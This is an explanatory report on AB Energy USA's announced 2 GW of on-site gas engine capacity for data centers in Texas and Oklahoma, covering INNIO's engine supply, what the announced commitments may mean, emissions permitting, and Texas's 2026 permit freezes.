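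AB's closest competitor may be 2G Energy, another European company that built its business on cogeneration and biogas plants. On 23 September, five days before AB's announcement, 2G Energy (2026) reported a 275 MW order for AI projects from Energy Vault, an American energy storage company.

Caterpillar is a much larger rival. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas found that it had 33% of the projects he tracked in mid-2026, the highest share of any manufacturer. He found permits for more than 8.8 GW of its equipment, including turbines from its subsidiary Solar Turbines. Permits can be issued well before construction, so Thomas's research firm, Cleanview, also tracks the machines that are running or being installed at American data centers. These are the five leading makers of those machines.

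| Maker | Operating | Under construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Turbines | 1,233 MW | 1,130 MW | 2,363 MW |
| INNIO Jenbacher | 443 MW | 1,065 MW | 1,507 MW |
| GE Vernova | 812 MW | 671 MW | 1,483 MW |
| Caterpillar | 155 MW | 767 MW | 923 MW |
| Siemens Energy | 43 MW | 689 MW | 732 MW |

Turbines still dominate the plants already running, which were built in the first rush. The two engine brands, Jenbacher and Caterpillar, have about 600 MW in operation but more than 1,800 MW under construction.

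### INNIO's order book

INNIO's largest data center customer in this period was VoltaGrid, the company behind the Shackelford County plant. In October 2025, INNIO announced the largest order in its history, for 92 power packs of 25 MW each, or 2.3 GW in total. The packs are almost certainly for the 2.3 GW that VoltaGrid had just promised to the cloud company Oracle, according to Data Center Frontier's *INNIO and VoltaGrid*. A second order, for 1.5 GW, followed in February 2026. *INNIO wins 1.5GW power equipment order from VoltaGrid* (Mishra, 2026) reported that INNIO would complete the deliveries by 2028.

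The second order included 300 engines, a mix of J624s and smaller J620s. Even if all 300 were J624s at their highest current rating, they would produce only about 1,340 MW. INNIO described the order as 1.5 GW of "power generation infrastructure", so the figure may include other equipment, or INNIO may have rounded up. The capacities stated for AB's orders match the engines' ratings almost exactly.

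In promoting the 2.3 GW order, INNIO also claimed that its engines are up to 10 percentage points more efficient than competing machines and would save more than $300 million a year in fuel. The dollar figure looks high for Texas. Raising efficiency from 35% to 45% at a 2.3 GW plant that runs at full power all year would save about 48 trillion Btu of gas, worth about $195 million at $4 per million Btu. Gas would have to cost more than $6 per million Btu for the saving to reach $300 million.

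VoltaGrid promises to handle the swings in AI computing demand without batteries, while Titus and Conduit both plan to install them. If VoltaGrid's approach works, it could avoid a considerable expense. The batteries AB's customers are paying for provide a second source of fast-acting power and can also carry some of the load when an engine stops.

Other customers placed orders through 2026. In April, Rehlko, an American power equipment company, reserved a long-term supply of engines, which INNIO's chief executive, Olaf Berlien, later put at 1.25 GW. A developer of very large data center campuses placed the 1.1 GW order in July, with deliveries running until 2031. In September, INNIO (2026) announced a firm order for 450 MW of containerized J624s, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *INNIO Q3 2026* (2026) identifies the buyer as Liberty Energy. INNIO's quarterly revenue from data center equipment rose from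 $107 million at the start of the year to $232 million and then $463 million.

To fill these orders, INNIO plans to raise its production capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. A new assembly line and more machining capacity around its main plant in Jenbach, Austria, should bring the total to 7 GW. Most of the remaining growth is planned for Waukesha, Wisconsin, from 2028 onward. INNIO is expanding existing plants instead of building on new sites, which it argues lowers the risk of delay.

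By mid-2026 INNIO had more than 15 GW of what it called committed business, over four times the capacity it had delivered in the previous year. The total combines firm equipment orders with slot reservations, which give a customer a place in the production schedule, usually in return for a deposit that INNIO keeps if the customer withdraws. INNIO declined to say how much of the total was reservations. Each slot is tied to a single project and customers cannot resell it, which should prevent the kind of trading that has developed around turbine slots.

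About 64% of the total, or nearly 10 GW, was for on-site power at data centers. INNIO had nothing left to sell for 2027, and Berlien said talks with new customers were mostly about 2029 to 2031. Engines became popular because they were available sooner than turbines, and the new orders are reducing that advantage. Wärtsilä's queue is also lengthening. Inspenet reports that deliveries for one US data center order will not begin until 2029.

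AB depends on INNIO's engine supply. The Titus and Conduit orders together call for up to 277 engines with 923 MW of capacity, about a quarter of what INNIO could build in 2025. AB is the world's largest wholesale buyer of Jenbacher engines, according to the Titus announcement. Conduit said that AB had reserved engines and assembly capacity for it under an earlier partnership. A long-standing customer that already holds production slots could still deliver in 2027, while a new customer could not. The number of slots AB holds is undisclosed.

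AB has to buy its engines from INNIO, which also competes with it for customers. INNIO has formed a joint venture with the Austrian container builder Gföllner to package Jenbacher engines in Trenton, New Jersey, and expected it to produce containers with well over 1 GW of capacity a year by 2028. INNIO has another packaging site in Waller, Texas, in the same part of the state as AB's American headquarters. It told analysts that it had priced its early data center products, which include more equipment than a bare engine, at lower margins than its usual business. AB has been packaging engines for decades, which may help it keep costs down.

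### Counting orders and announcements

In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter. Cleanview's current total is 126.6 GW across 116 plants. The two totals measure different things, and the 75 GW is not simply the most reliable part of the 126.6 GW.

SemiAnalysis starts with the manufacturers. It counts generating equipment once a buyer has placed a binding order, and it tries to match every order to a project. It doesn't count published plans for which the developer has bought no machines.

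Cleanview starts with the sites. Its researchers search air permits, company filings and press releases for American data centers that intend to generate their own power, then use satellite images to check for construction. A project enters the count when its developer announces it, and the total includes every later stage up to a running plant. In mid-2026, when the count was about 90 GW, Thomas divided it as follows:

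| Stage | Share | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 2.2% | 2 GW |
| Under construction | 1.2% | 1 GW |
| Permitted | 36% | 32 GW |
| Announced or in early planning | 60% | 54 GW |

About 35 GW had reached the permit stage or beyond, less than half of the 75 GW of orders that SemiAnalysis counted. Part of the gap exists because SemiAnalysis published its count later, and part may come from orders outside the United States. But many developers must also be ordering machines before they have permission to run them, which is a reasonable risk given the wait for equipment. A plant with a binding order may therefore not have a permit, or even a site.

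A permit also doesn't prove that a developer has ordered engines. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for a permit covering 5,230 MW of generation. Holbrook and colleagues found that its gas supply contract provided enough gas to run only about 750 MW of the engines it had ordered. The developer may sign more contracts later, or it may have applied for far more capacity than it expects to build.

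Counts of announcements also differ widely. In February 2026, Cleanview had identified 56 GW at 46 data centers. A month later, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported a BloombergNEF count of about 114 GW of planned gas generation, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States. Both firms used permits and company announcements. They probably disagreed about which plans were serious enough to include, and whether to count a campus's later phases, which might never go ahead.

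A signed agreement may commit the buyer to very little. In October 2026 Venture Global, a gas export company, signed agreements with GE Vernova and Baker Hughes for up to 11.5 GW of generating equipment. According to Enerdata's *Venture Global signs deal for 11.5 GW of gas-fired power units* (2026), these allow the company to sign reservation agreements later. A reservation would hold factory capacity, and a purchase order would commit the buyer to particular machines. Conduit had placed a purchase order with AB. Titus had an agreement for a maximum number of modules, which is more specific than Venture Global's agreements but weaker than a purchase order for all 202.

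SemiAnalysis was more optimistic than Cleanview about how much on-site generation would be operating by the end of 2026. It expects on-site plants in the United States to power about 3 GW of computing by then, which requires between 3.8 and 5.5 GW of generating capacity. In the middle of the year, Cleanview forecast only about 3 GW of generating capacity by the same date. Cleanview's October count of 4.9 GW in operation suggests that SemiAnalysis's forecast was more accurate.

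Cleanview projected 5 to 13 GW for the end of 2027. The upper figure assumes that every project with a signed tenant opens on time, and the lower one allows for widespread delays. The October count was already almost 5 GW. If AB's customers keep to their schedules, Titus and Conduit would together have about 700 MW of ECOMAX modules running by the end of 2027.

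## The announcement of 28 September 2026

Three days after the announcement, the energy research firm Enerdata reported in a two-sentence summary that AB Energy USA had "secured approximately 2 GW of power generation capacity" for the five projects.

The summary doesn't name the customers or sites, or give delivery dates, price or service terms. It also doesn't specify which ECOMAX model AB will supply, how many modules it will build or how the 2 GW divides between the two states. The data centers might also have grid connections, since "on-site" describes only where the engines will stand. AB's full release may include some of these details. No later statement from AB, INNIO or a customer identifying the five projects had surfaced by early December.

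Gruppo AB, the Italian group behind AB Energy USA, gave more detail about the Conduit order in 2025. It named the customer, the two states and the number of modules, and quoted Conduit's chief executive. But many large power deals have an unnamed customer. Enerdata's *Williams advances 2.5 GW gas-fired power project in Texas (US)* (2026) describes one from December, in which the energy company Williams agreed to develop a 2.5 GW plant for an unnamed operator of large cloud services. Williams named the project, Argo, and called its contracts "definitive agreements", which is a much clearer term than "secured".

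### What "secured" can mean

Companies in this market use "secured" for very different commitments. *ElectriGen Secures 1.8-GW Power Development Deal for AI Data Center Infrastructure* (Cook, 2026) describes a plan for two 900 MW gas plants in Texas that rests on a non-binding letter of intent. The letter outlines a 15-year supply contract with five-year extensions, but the parties still have to negotiate the definitive agreements.

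INNIO Group also described its framework agreement with Rehlko as "securing" 1.25 GW of engines over three years. That total includes 700 MW that Rehlko had already firmly reserved, so the agreement added only 550 MW.

The main kinds of commitment are as follows, from weakest to strongest.

| Commitment | What the buyer has promised | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing binding | ElectriGen, 1.8 GW |
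| Slot reservation | Usually a deposit, which the seller keeps if the buyer withdraws | Rehlko's first 700 MW |
| Framework or supply agreement | Terms for buying up to a certain quantity, with varying obligations to buy it | Rehlko, 1.25 GW; Titus, up to 673 MW |
| Purchase order | To buy particular machines | Conduit, 250 MW |

A financed project is further along than a purchase order, because its developer has the money for the whole plant as well as the engines. A company can order engines without having a financed project to put them in. Conduit's chief executive, Matt Herpich, described the company's 300 MW of modules as "available for our planned 2027 off-grid deployments", which suggests that Conduit bought at least some of them before it had settled every project. Holbrook and colleagues report that a resale market for turbines is emerging because some projects have failed after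 their developers placed firm orders.

The September announcement also leaves unclear what AB, the seller, secured and from whom. In the 2025 announcement by Titus Low Carbon Ventures, it was the buyer that had secured a supply of engines. AB may have won contracts from the developers of the five projects, or it may have reserved 2 GW of engines from INNIO for projects it expects to supply.

In Enerdata's headline, AB secures "power projects". This wording favors the first reading, although it may not be AB's. AB also wrote in its March release that it had "secured projects". The mention of five particular projects doesn't settle the question, because INNIO ties each production slot to a single project, so a company that had only reserved slots could still count the projects behind them.

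AB's earlier use of "secured" is probably the best guide to what it means here. If the March figure of about 1 GW included Titus, AB was already applying the word to an agreement for *up to* 202 modules, with a developer that was looking for tenants and capital when it signed. The September total may well be a similar mixture of purchase orders and looser supply agreements. The wording is compatible with purchase orders for all 2 GW, but it doesn't establish that they exist or that the five projects have financing, which depends on lenders and tenants who may have no contract with AB.

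### How much of the 2 GW is new

The September total could include all, some or none of the 973 MW in the Titus and Conduit orders. Adding the September and March figures gives 3 GW of American business for AB, but may count some of the same engines twice.

| Earlier orders inside the 2 GW | New capacity | Total with Titus and Conduit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 MW | 2,973 MW |
| Titus only | 1,327 MW | 2,300 MW |
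| Titus and all of Conduit | 1,027 MW | 2,000 MW |

The third case is the least likely. It counts all the modules Conduit Power bought for Texas and Wyoming, but the five projects are in Texas and Oklahoma, so the company would have had to move those meant for Wyoming to another state. The total could still include Conduit's Texas modules, which would put the new capacity between the second and third cases.

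The Titus order fits the September description well, since all of it is for on-site generation at data center campuses in Texas. AB also had a reason to publish a running total, because "2 GW" follows naturally from the "1 GW" it had announced six months earlier. In the March release, AB Energy USA's chief commercial officer, Giuseppe Fiorella, called 2025 "a record year", and the Titus and Conduit deals were both signed that year.

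On the other hand, the March figure covered "power generation" as well as data centers, while the September figure covers only data centers, so the two do not measure quite the same total. Readers would also ordinarily take an announcement of capacity for five projects to mean five new ones. Overall, the thin evidence available leans slightly toward including Titus.

Some of the growth may also have come from existing customers. Titus called its 673 MW the initial step in a "multi-gigawatt" program, and Sailo reported that the two companies were considering further tranches. If Titus had doubled its order, it would account for two-thirds of the 2 GW, and AB could have doubled its American business without finding many new customers.

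At least about 1 GW of the 2 GW appears to be new since March, however much the total overlaps with earlier orders. In March, AB put everything it had recently secured at about 1 GW, and the September figure is twice that for Texas and Oklahoma alone.

### Size and value

The number of modules depends on whether AB uses the J620 engine, as in the Titus and Conduit orders, or the larger J624. These estimates treat the 2 GW as nameplate capacity and use 4.25 MW per J624, the figure SemiAnalysis gives for the engines in Shackelford County.

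| | With J620 engines | With J624 engines |
|---|---|---|
| Output per module | 3.33 MW | 4.25 MW |
| Modules for 2 GW | About 600 | About 470 |
| Modules for an average project of 400 MW | About 120 | About 94 |

At the J624's full rating of 4.459 MW, the total would fall to about 450 modules. The five projects average 400 MW but could also differ widely in size. For example, one project of 1,200 MW and four of 200 MW would give the same average.

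At the price per kilowatt that Deganello reported for the Conduit order, which included maintenance, 2 GW would be worth at least €1.6 billion, or about $1.8 billion. Perhaps as much as $800 million of that would go to INNIO for engines, judging by the price of its 1.1 GW order in July. If only half of AB's 2 GW is new, the new business would be worth about €800 million.

Even the smaller amount is more than AB's revenue target for 2025. The price could have risen or fallen since Conduit signed. Larger buyers usually get discounts, but the queue for engines has grown. At the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic paid for OnePWR's orders, 2 GW would cost $4 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, identifies those machines as Caterpillar generators. The $2,000 price may also include a premium for early delivery.

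The five projects together are smaller than the plant in Shackelford County. At that plant's ratio of engine capacity to computing, 2 GW would support about 1.1 GW of computing. Developers that kept only 5% of their engines in reserve and achieved a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 could support about 1.5 GW, but they would have less protection against breakdowns.

### Whether AB and INNIO can build it

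For INNIO, 2 GW is a large order but not an unprecedented one. In size, AB's five projects would fall between VoltaGrid's two orders.

The 2 GW of engines for the new projects would take 57% of the 3.5 GW a year that INNIO could produce in 2025. Over three years, they would take about 19% of that capacity each year, and less than 10% once INNIO reaches 7 GW a year. But INNIO is sold out for 2027, so AB can deliver the engines that year only if it had already reserved production slots for them.

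AB's own capacity is harder to judge, because the known figures cover the plants it has installed, not what its factory could build. Between 2019 and 2025 it added about 700 plants totaling 650 MW, or roughly 117 plants and 108 MW a year. To deliver 2 GW over three years, it would need to supply 667 MW a year, about six times its 2019 to 2025 average.

The increase looks more manageable when counted in modules. Six hundred ECOMAX 33s over three years is 200 a year, less than twice the number of plants AB has been installing annually. The ECOMAX 33 is bigger than the machines in most of those plants, but much of the assembly work is probably similar. If AB's first factory was already close to full, the second one it planned in Orzinuovi would bring production to roughly 230 modules a year. The data center projects would then take up most of that capacity, leaving little for AB's other customers,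 such as hospitals, dairies and food factories.

This comparison is rough because some of the earlier plants contained several modules and the first factory may have had spare capacity. It also assumes a three-year schedule. If AB had to deliver everything in two years, it would need to build 300 modules a year, which might exceed the two factories' capacity.

AB Energy USA said in March that the group had more than 1,500 employees, up from about 1,300 in 2025. In the United States, it expected to add 45 jobs in 2026 and 30 a year for the following five years, a total of 195. The group has about one service technician for every five or six plants. At that ratio, 600 modules would need around 110 technicians. That is more than half of the planned American jobs, which also include engineers and integration staff. Engines that run around the clock at a data center may need more maintenance than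 the average plant. AB made the hiring plan before it announced the 2 GW and may have raised it since.

### Which projects they might be

AB's five projects could match many planned plants. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an environmental group, counted 74 planned gas plants that would connect directly to American data centers, and Cleanview's list of behind-the-meter plants is longer. Any match between those lists and AB's projects is an inference until a developer or a permit confirms it.

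Engine size can rule out some plants as AB's. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) reports that Misae Gas Power has a permit for 206 generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. The generators average 2.5 MW each, about a quarter less than a J620's output, so the plant is unlikely to be one of AB's unless it uses a mix of machines.

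Engine size alone can't confirm a match, however, because VoltaGrid and INNIO also package Jenbacher engines. A permit application that listed 120 J620s would fit a competitor's project as well as one of AB's.

In Texas, the most plausible matches are the companies that have already bought from AB. Titus's power parks fit best, followed by Conduit's Texas sites. Even if the five projects included both companies' entire orders, more than 1 GW would have to come from larger orders by the same companies or from customers not yet publicly named. The buyer may also change before a plant opens. Anthropic's generators, for example, belonged to OnePWR in the summer but had a different owner by November.

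Oklahoma should be easier to search because it has far fewer projects. According to Kiowa County Press' *Some data centers are building their own power plants*, Cleanview knew of fewer than 30 planned data centers in the state in early August, and most of those with public plans were intended to use the grid. They include IREN's Kiowa campus (the largest proposal in the state), Project Mustang in Claremore, and the Luther Horizon Technology Park.

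Of the sites the article lists, only the Chickasha Airport Industrial Park, southwest of Oklahoma City, is a possible location for a data center with its own power plant. Officials announced a project there in 2025, but Kiowa County Press found no firm public plans a year later. A manufacturer at the Tulsa Port of Catoosa also intends to generate its own power, but its stated business is aerospace, energy and advanced manufacturing. Chickasha is the better guess for AB only because of that possible combination of data center and power plant, and no public information connects the site to the company.

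State permit records offer another lead. The Oklahoma Department of Environmental Quality's *DEQ Information on Data Centers* lists an issued air permit for a facility in Payne County called Solarity Power Systems. The name suggests power generation, and the permit is in the "major" category, which can apply to large gas plants. But a data center with enough diesel backup generators can also need a major permit, and the list doesn't include equipment. The permit documents would show whether the facility has gas engines and, if so, which make.

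## Air permits and politics in Texas and Oklahoma, 2025 to December 2026

Developers can order gas engines before they have an air permit, but they need the permit before they build the plant. Texas has no siting board for power plants and no general environmental review law, so the air permit is the main state approval a private gas plant needs, according to a legal commentary from the University of Houston. People who object to a plant's noise or water use have few other proceedings in which to fight it. In 2026 the permits became an election issue, and Texas stopped issuing them to data centers a week before AB announced its five projects.

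### Potential to emit

Regulators classify a plant by its potential to emit, which is the tonnage of each pollutant it would release in a year of running at full capacity, subject to any enforceable limits. American rules use short tons of 2,000 pounds, or about 0.907 tonnes. For gas engines, NOx and carbon monoxide matter most.

Holbrook and colleagues describe two federal emissions thresholds. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of any one pollutant goes through a major-source review called Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD). Its owner must install the best available control technology, model the effect on local air, usually supply a year of monitoring data, and allow at least 30 days for public comment. The regulator has up to a year after receiving a complete application to decide. A plant that could emit 100 tons or more a year needs a Title V operating permit,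 which gathers all its obligations into one enforceable document. Owners apply for that permit within 12 months of starting up, so it doesn't delay the opening.

The thresholds are much lower where the air already fails the federal ozone standard. In Dallas and Houston, a plant becomes a major source at 25 tons of NOx a year. It must then meet the lowest achievable emission rate and pay for other local sources to cut their emissions by more than the plant emits.

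The five projects in AB's announcement average 400 MW. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour for a plant with exhaust treatment. At that rate, a 400 MW site running flat out would emit:

400,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g/kWh = 350 million grams, or 386 short tons a year

A plant emits 250 tons at about 259 MW and 25 tons at about 26 MW. In Dallas or Houston, an eighth ECOMAX 33 would put a site over the 25-ton threshold. An average AB project would therefore be a major source anywhere in Texas, unless its owner ran the engines less or cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly.

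| 400 MW site | NOx per year |
|---|---|
| Full output, 0.10 g/kWh | 386 tons |
| Output capped at an average of 250 MW, 0.10 g/kWh | 241 tons |
| Full output, 0.06 g/kWh | 232 tons |
| Full output, 0.19 g/kWh | About 730 tons |

The last row is an estimate based on AB's published figure of less than 75 mg/m³ for an ECOMAX 33 with SCR. If AB measures at the 5% oxygen reference common in Europe, the engine produces about 2.5 cubic meters of exhaust per kilowatt-hour, so it could emit up to 0.19 grams per kilowatt-hour. Actual emissions may be well below that, and a larger catalyst or more urea would reduce them. But a buyer in Texas would need AB to guarantee a much lower figure than its catalog lists.

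Capping the plant's output works only for some sites. At 0.10 g/kWh, a 400 MW plant would have to stay at or below 65% of its maximum yearly output. A data center runs day and night, so its operator can't shut the plant for a third of the year. A plant with many spare engines can accept such a cap more easily because it rarely runs all its engines at once. With the same proportion of spares as the Shackelford County plant, a 400 MW site would have a load of about 270 MW and emit about 260 tons a year, so slightly cleaner exhaust would bring it under the limit.

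Regulators call a plant a "synthetic minor" source if only a cap keeps it below the major-source threshold. If the owner later relaxes the cap, the whole plant goes through major-source review as if it were new. This constrains a company like Titus, which describes its first 673 MW as the start of a much larger program.

Regulators also have to find the cap credible. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico originally planned two turbine plants, each with emissions capped just under 250 tons. One had the potential to emit 521 tons of NOx, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. State regulators decided that they couldn't in practice enforce a limit so close to 250, and the developer lowered both caps to 245. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells. That switch would be much more expensive for a buyer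 that had already paid for several hundred gas engines.

### Carbon dioxide from 2 GW

Carbon dioxide is by far the largest emission from AB's projects, but it doesn't count toward the 100- and 250-ton thresholds. If it did, a large gas plant would exceed them within an hour. Engines totaling 2 GW and running at full power all year would emit 7.9 million tonnes, based on the ECOMAX 33's rate of about 450 grams per kilowatt-hour.

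Figures for other gas plants that serve data centers give similar results. Route Fifty reported the greenhouse gas limits in the permit for GW Ranch, a 7.65 GW project in West Texas, and the expected emissions of Fermi America's Project Matador. The Environmental Integrity Project's national estimate comes from Argus Media's *Texas leads US push to power data centers with gas* (2026). The last column scales each figure to 2 GW, assuming the sources use short tons.

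| Basis | Capacity | Greenhouse gases per year | Scaled to 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW Ranch | 7.65 GW | 33 million tons | 7.8 million tonnes |
| Project Matador | 6 GW | 24 million tons | 7.3 million tonnes |
| 74 planned US plants | 143 GW | 662 million tons | 8.4 million tonnes |

These are all upper limits. If AB's customers keep the same proportion of spare engines as the Shackelford County plant, 2 GW of engines would serve a load of about 1.4 GW and emit about 5.4 million tonnes. The national estimate should be reduced by more, because it assumes that developers build all 74 plants. The Environmental Integrity Project compares its total to Australia's annual emissions. It counted 32 of the plants in Texas, including one in San Antonio and one north of El Paso, both in areas that fail the ozone standard.

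### How Texas permits a plant in three weeks

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) offers gas plants three main routes.

| Route | Typical use | Public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Small sources, including backup diesel generators | No individual notice or hearing |
| Standard permit | Gas plants below the major-source lines | None for individual plants |
| PSD permit | Plants above the 250-ton line | Comment period, and residents can request a hearing |

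TCEQ writes the terms of a standard permit in advance and takes public comment when it adopts them, after which each developer only registers its plant. Texas has had a standard permit for power plants since 2007 and added one for natural gas generators on 30 January 2025. According to TCEQ (2025), the new permit allows more flexibility than a permit by rule and covers generators that produce power for their owner or operator, for sale to the grid, or both. It is unclear from that short description whether the permit covers a company like Conduit, which would own an off-grid plant and sell the power to a separate data center company.

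The permit process is quick and cheap. Holbrook and colleagues found that a 560 MW fuel cell plant paid a $900 fee and got its authorization 26 days after TCEQ received the application. They don't treat such a permit as evidence that a project will go ahead.

The best-known example with gas engines is Misae Gas Power's plant outside San Antonio. The company applied on 23 December 2025 to install 206 generators with 519 MW of capacity, and TCEQ approved them 22 days later, on 14 January 2026. The permit allows the plant to emit 133 tons of particulate matter and 10 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year.

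The University of Houston commentary uses a 519 MW engine plant, evidently Misae's, to show how fast even a full PSD review can be in Texas. It attributes the speed to a program that lets applicants pay extra for overtime and contract reviewers. But a PSD review includes at least 30 days of public comment, so it can't be completed in 22 days. Misae more likely used a standard permit. If so, its engines would have to emit no more than about 0.05 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, half the rate in the 400 MW example, to stay below 250 tons at full output. Otherwise, the company would have to accept a cap.

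Misae's approval is encouraging for AB's customers because it covers a plant that uses similar engines and is larger than their average project. Griffin Bird, an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project, said in a Texas Tribune article republished by Route Fifty that many data center gas plants of up to 500 MW had received Texas permits within a month. In normal times, a company with engines on order for 2027 could wait until quite late to apply for a permit.

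The PSD route takes longer but has seldom stopped a plant. Neighbors of the 1.2 GW Sandow Lakes plant east of Austin asked for a hearing on its permit, but TCEQ's commissioners refused in October 2025, after 45 seconds by the opponents' count. In February 2026 they also refused hearings on Project Matador, against the advice of the agency's public interest lawyers. A 2015 state law also treats the draft permit as initial proof that the applicant has met the legal requirements, so opponents have to supply evidence to the contrary.

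Public pressure may be more effective before the commissioners vote. In June 2026 the power company NRG withdrew its application for a gas plant at Comanche Circle, a data center complex that Sailfish is developing. Campbell (2026) reported that opponents had sent TCEQ more than 11,000 comments. Neither NRG nor TCEQ had publicly explained the withdrawal.

### The case against standard permits

The Environmental Integrity Project estimates that about two dozen of the roughly 130 gas plants proposed in Texas will use the standard permit, and it thinks some of them shouldn't qualify. In April 2025 the group and the Sierra Club wrote to TCEQ and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about plants that had already registered. The letter concerned plants meant to supply the grid, but the University of Houston commentary argues that the same reasoning applies to plants at data centers.

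Texas rules bar a new major source from using a standard permit. Some owners promise in their registrations to keep yearly emissions just below 250 tons, but the registrations include no limit on operating hours, no rolling total that an inspector could check during the year, and too little monitoring to prove a violation. The groups argue that such a promise isn't an enforceable limit. Without an enforceable limit, regulators have to count the plant's emissions at full output, which can put it above 250 tons. In that case, the owner needed a PSD permit and built the plant illegally without one.

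A second argument concerns formaldehyde, which gas engines and turbines produce when fuel burns incompletely. Federal law sets a separate threshold of 10 tons a year for any single hazardous pollutant. The groups say that developers estimated their emissions from tests at high load, when combustion is most complete, and that an average over all loads would put the plants above 10 tons. Misae's permit is already at about 10 tons, so a slightly higher estimate could put it over the threshold and change its status. At the same rate per megawatt, a 400 MW site would emit 7.7 tons a year, 2.3 tons below the threshold.

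Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* found a similar pattern in permits for data centers themselves. At least 38 data centers in Texas had used permits by rule or standard permits since 2024, mostly for backup diesel generators. For more than half of them, estimated NOx emissions were just below a threshold. The estimate for a Vantage data center near San Antonio was 99.8 tons, and the threshold was 100.

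Floodlight also reports that in 2024 the developer Crusoe obtained minor permits for 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators at OpenAI's campus in Abilene. A year later, with construction well advanced, it applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, said this could violate the agency's policy that regulators should judge a project as a whole. EPA handbooks call a minor permit that precedes a planned major one a "sham permit".

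TCEQ answered that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. It also disputed a claim that it was too overloaded to enforce them, citing more than 100,000 investigations in 2025. Crusoe said the first 10 turbines would provide only backup power, although their permits allow continuous use. Developers argue that on-site plants keep data centers from competing with households for grid power. Many large cloud companies say wind and solar vary too much to supply a data center on their own.

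TCEQ's reply doesn't address the main legal question, whether a yearly emissions cap is meaningful without the monitoring to enforce it. New Mexico's regulators had a similar concern about Project Jupiter, though they accepted a cap only slightly lower. The environmental groups have a harder time getting anyone to act on their argument, because EPA would have to overrule a state agency or residents would have to sue, and the US Justice Department has challenged the constitutionality of such citizen suits in a case about xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

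An AB customer that uses a standard permit is therefore unlikely to lose it soon. But a gas engine can run for decades, and a later administration or court could take the other view. A developer can reduce that risk by accepting hourly limits and continuous monitoring from the start, which would cost little compared with the engines. Developers that divide a large campus into several smaller permits face a greater risk.

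### Abbott's two freezes

In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development. By the summer of 2026 data centers had become unpopular with voters in both parties, and one poll put Abbott only a point ahead of the Democratic candidate, Gina Hinojosa. On 3 August he ordered the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before approving any more.

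In the letter, Abbott (2026) said pending connection requests totaled 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and that about 90% of the new requests came from data centers. According to TechSpot, only 28 of 377 data center companies replied to an earlier state survey about their power and water use. The audit's questions covered both again, along with tax breaks, ownership, noise and other effects on neighbors.

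Because of the order, ERCOT postponed the process for "Batch Zero", the first group of large customers waiting for grid power that it would study together. It had been about to tell developers which of them qualified. *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* (Webb, 2026) explained that this group could get most of the power available until 2032, while later groups might wait years for new transmission lines.

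The audit covered any data center in ERCOT's connection process, including those that also planned on-site generation. TechSpot reported that the freeze exempted projects with their own power because they don't need the grid, but that is true only of off-grid sites. Titus wants a grid connection for its power parks, so a freeze could delay the connection without stopping the engines. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that projects with their own generation were better aligned with the state's policy. Gas engines with dry coolers also use very little water, which should help their owners answer one of the audit's main questions.

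For seven weeks, an AB customer with no grid connection and no air permit was better off than its competitors. The industry reacted calmly. A spokesman for the Data Center Coalition told Axios (*Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals*, 2026) that the review could show which companies used water and energy responsibly. Hinojosa, who had already called for a halt to construction, said the pause could last a single day. The letter set no deadline, and Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) stressed that it was not a moratorium on data center development.

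Regulators also had little power to act on some of the information they were collecting. *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (Warner and Thornton, 2026) reports that officials told state legislators on 19 August that they had no explicit authority over the effects on communities and would rely on voluntary statements from developers.

The second freeze directly affected on-site power. On 21 September, Abbott told TCEQ to stop issuing "all permits related to data center projects" until ERCOT completed its review, including air permits for gas plants and the stormwater permits that large sites need before clearing land. AB announced its 2 GW on 28 September, a week into the freeze. For the next seven weeks, any of its Texas customers without a permit could not have obtained one.

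The halt was less complete than Abbott had promised. In October the consumer group Public Citizen identified at least six stormwater permits that TCEQ had approved after the order (Foxhall 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). TCEQ suspended them, then shut down its automated online filing system and required paper applications. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour 2026) reports 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, a total that includes actions other than new permit approvals.

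*Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reported that Cleanview, which checks the state's air permit database every day, saw no approvals for data center gas plants for almost two months. The order therefore stopped the permits that AB's customers would need, even while TCEQ approved some others.

A two-month delay would do little harm to a developer who expected to use a standard permit and whose engines were due in late 2027, but it could be costly for one whose equipment was about to arrive. At the Conduit price, the modules for a 400 MW site cost about $370 million, including some maintenance, and the buyer would have to store them while its data center had no power. The law firm Troutman (2026) advised companies with commitments tied to grid connection dates to check what their contracts said about changes in the law, events outside their control and termination,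 and engine buyers have the same reasons to check theirs.

### The election and the rush before 19 January

On 3 November Hinojosa defeated Abbott and became the first Democrat elected governor of Texas in more than three decades. Ten days later Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed its normal reviews. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) dates the first new approvals to Monday 16 November.

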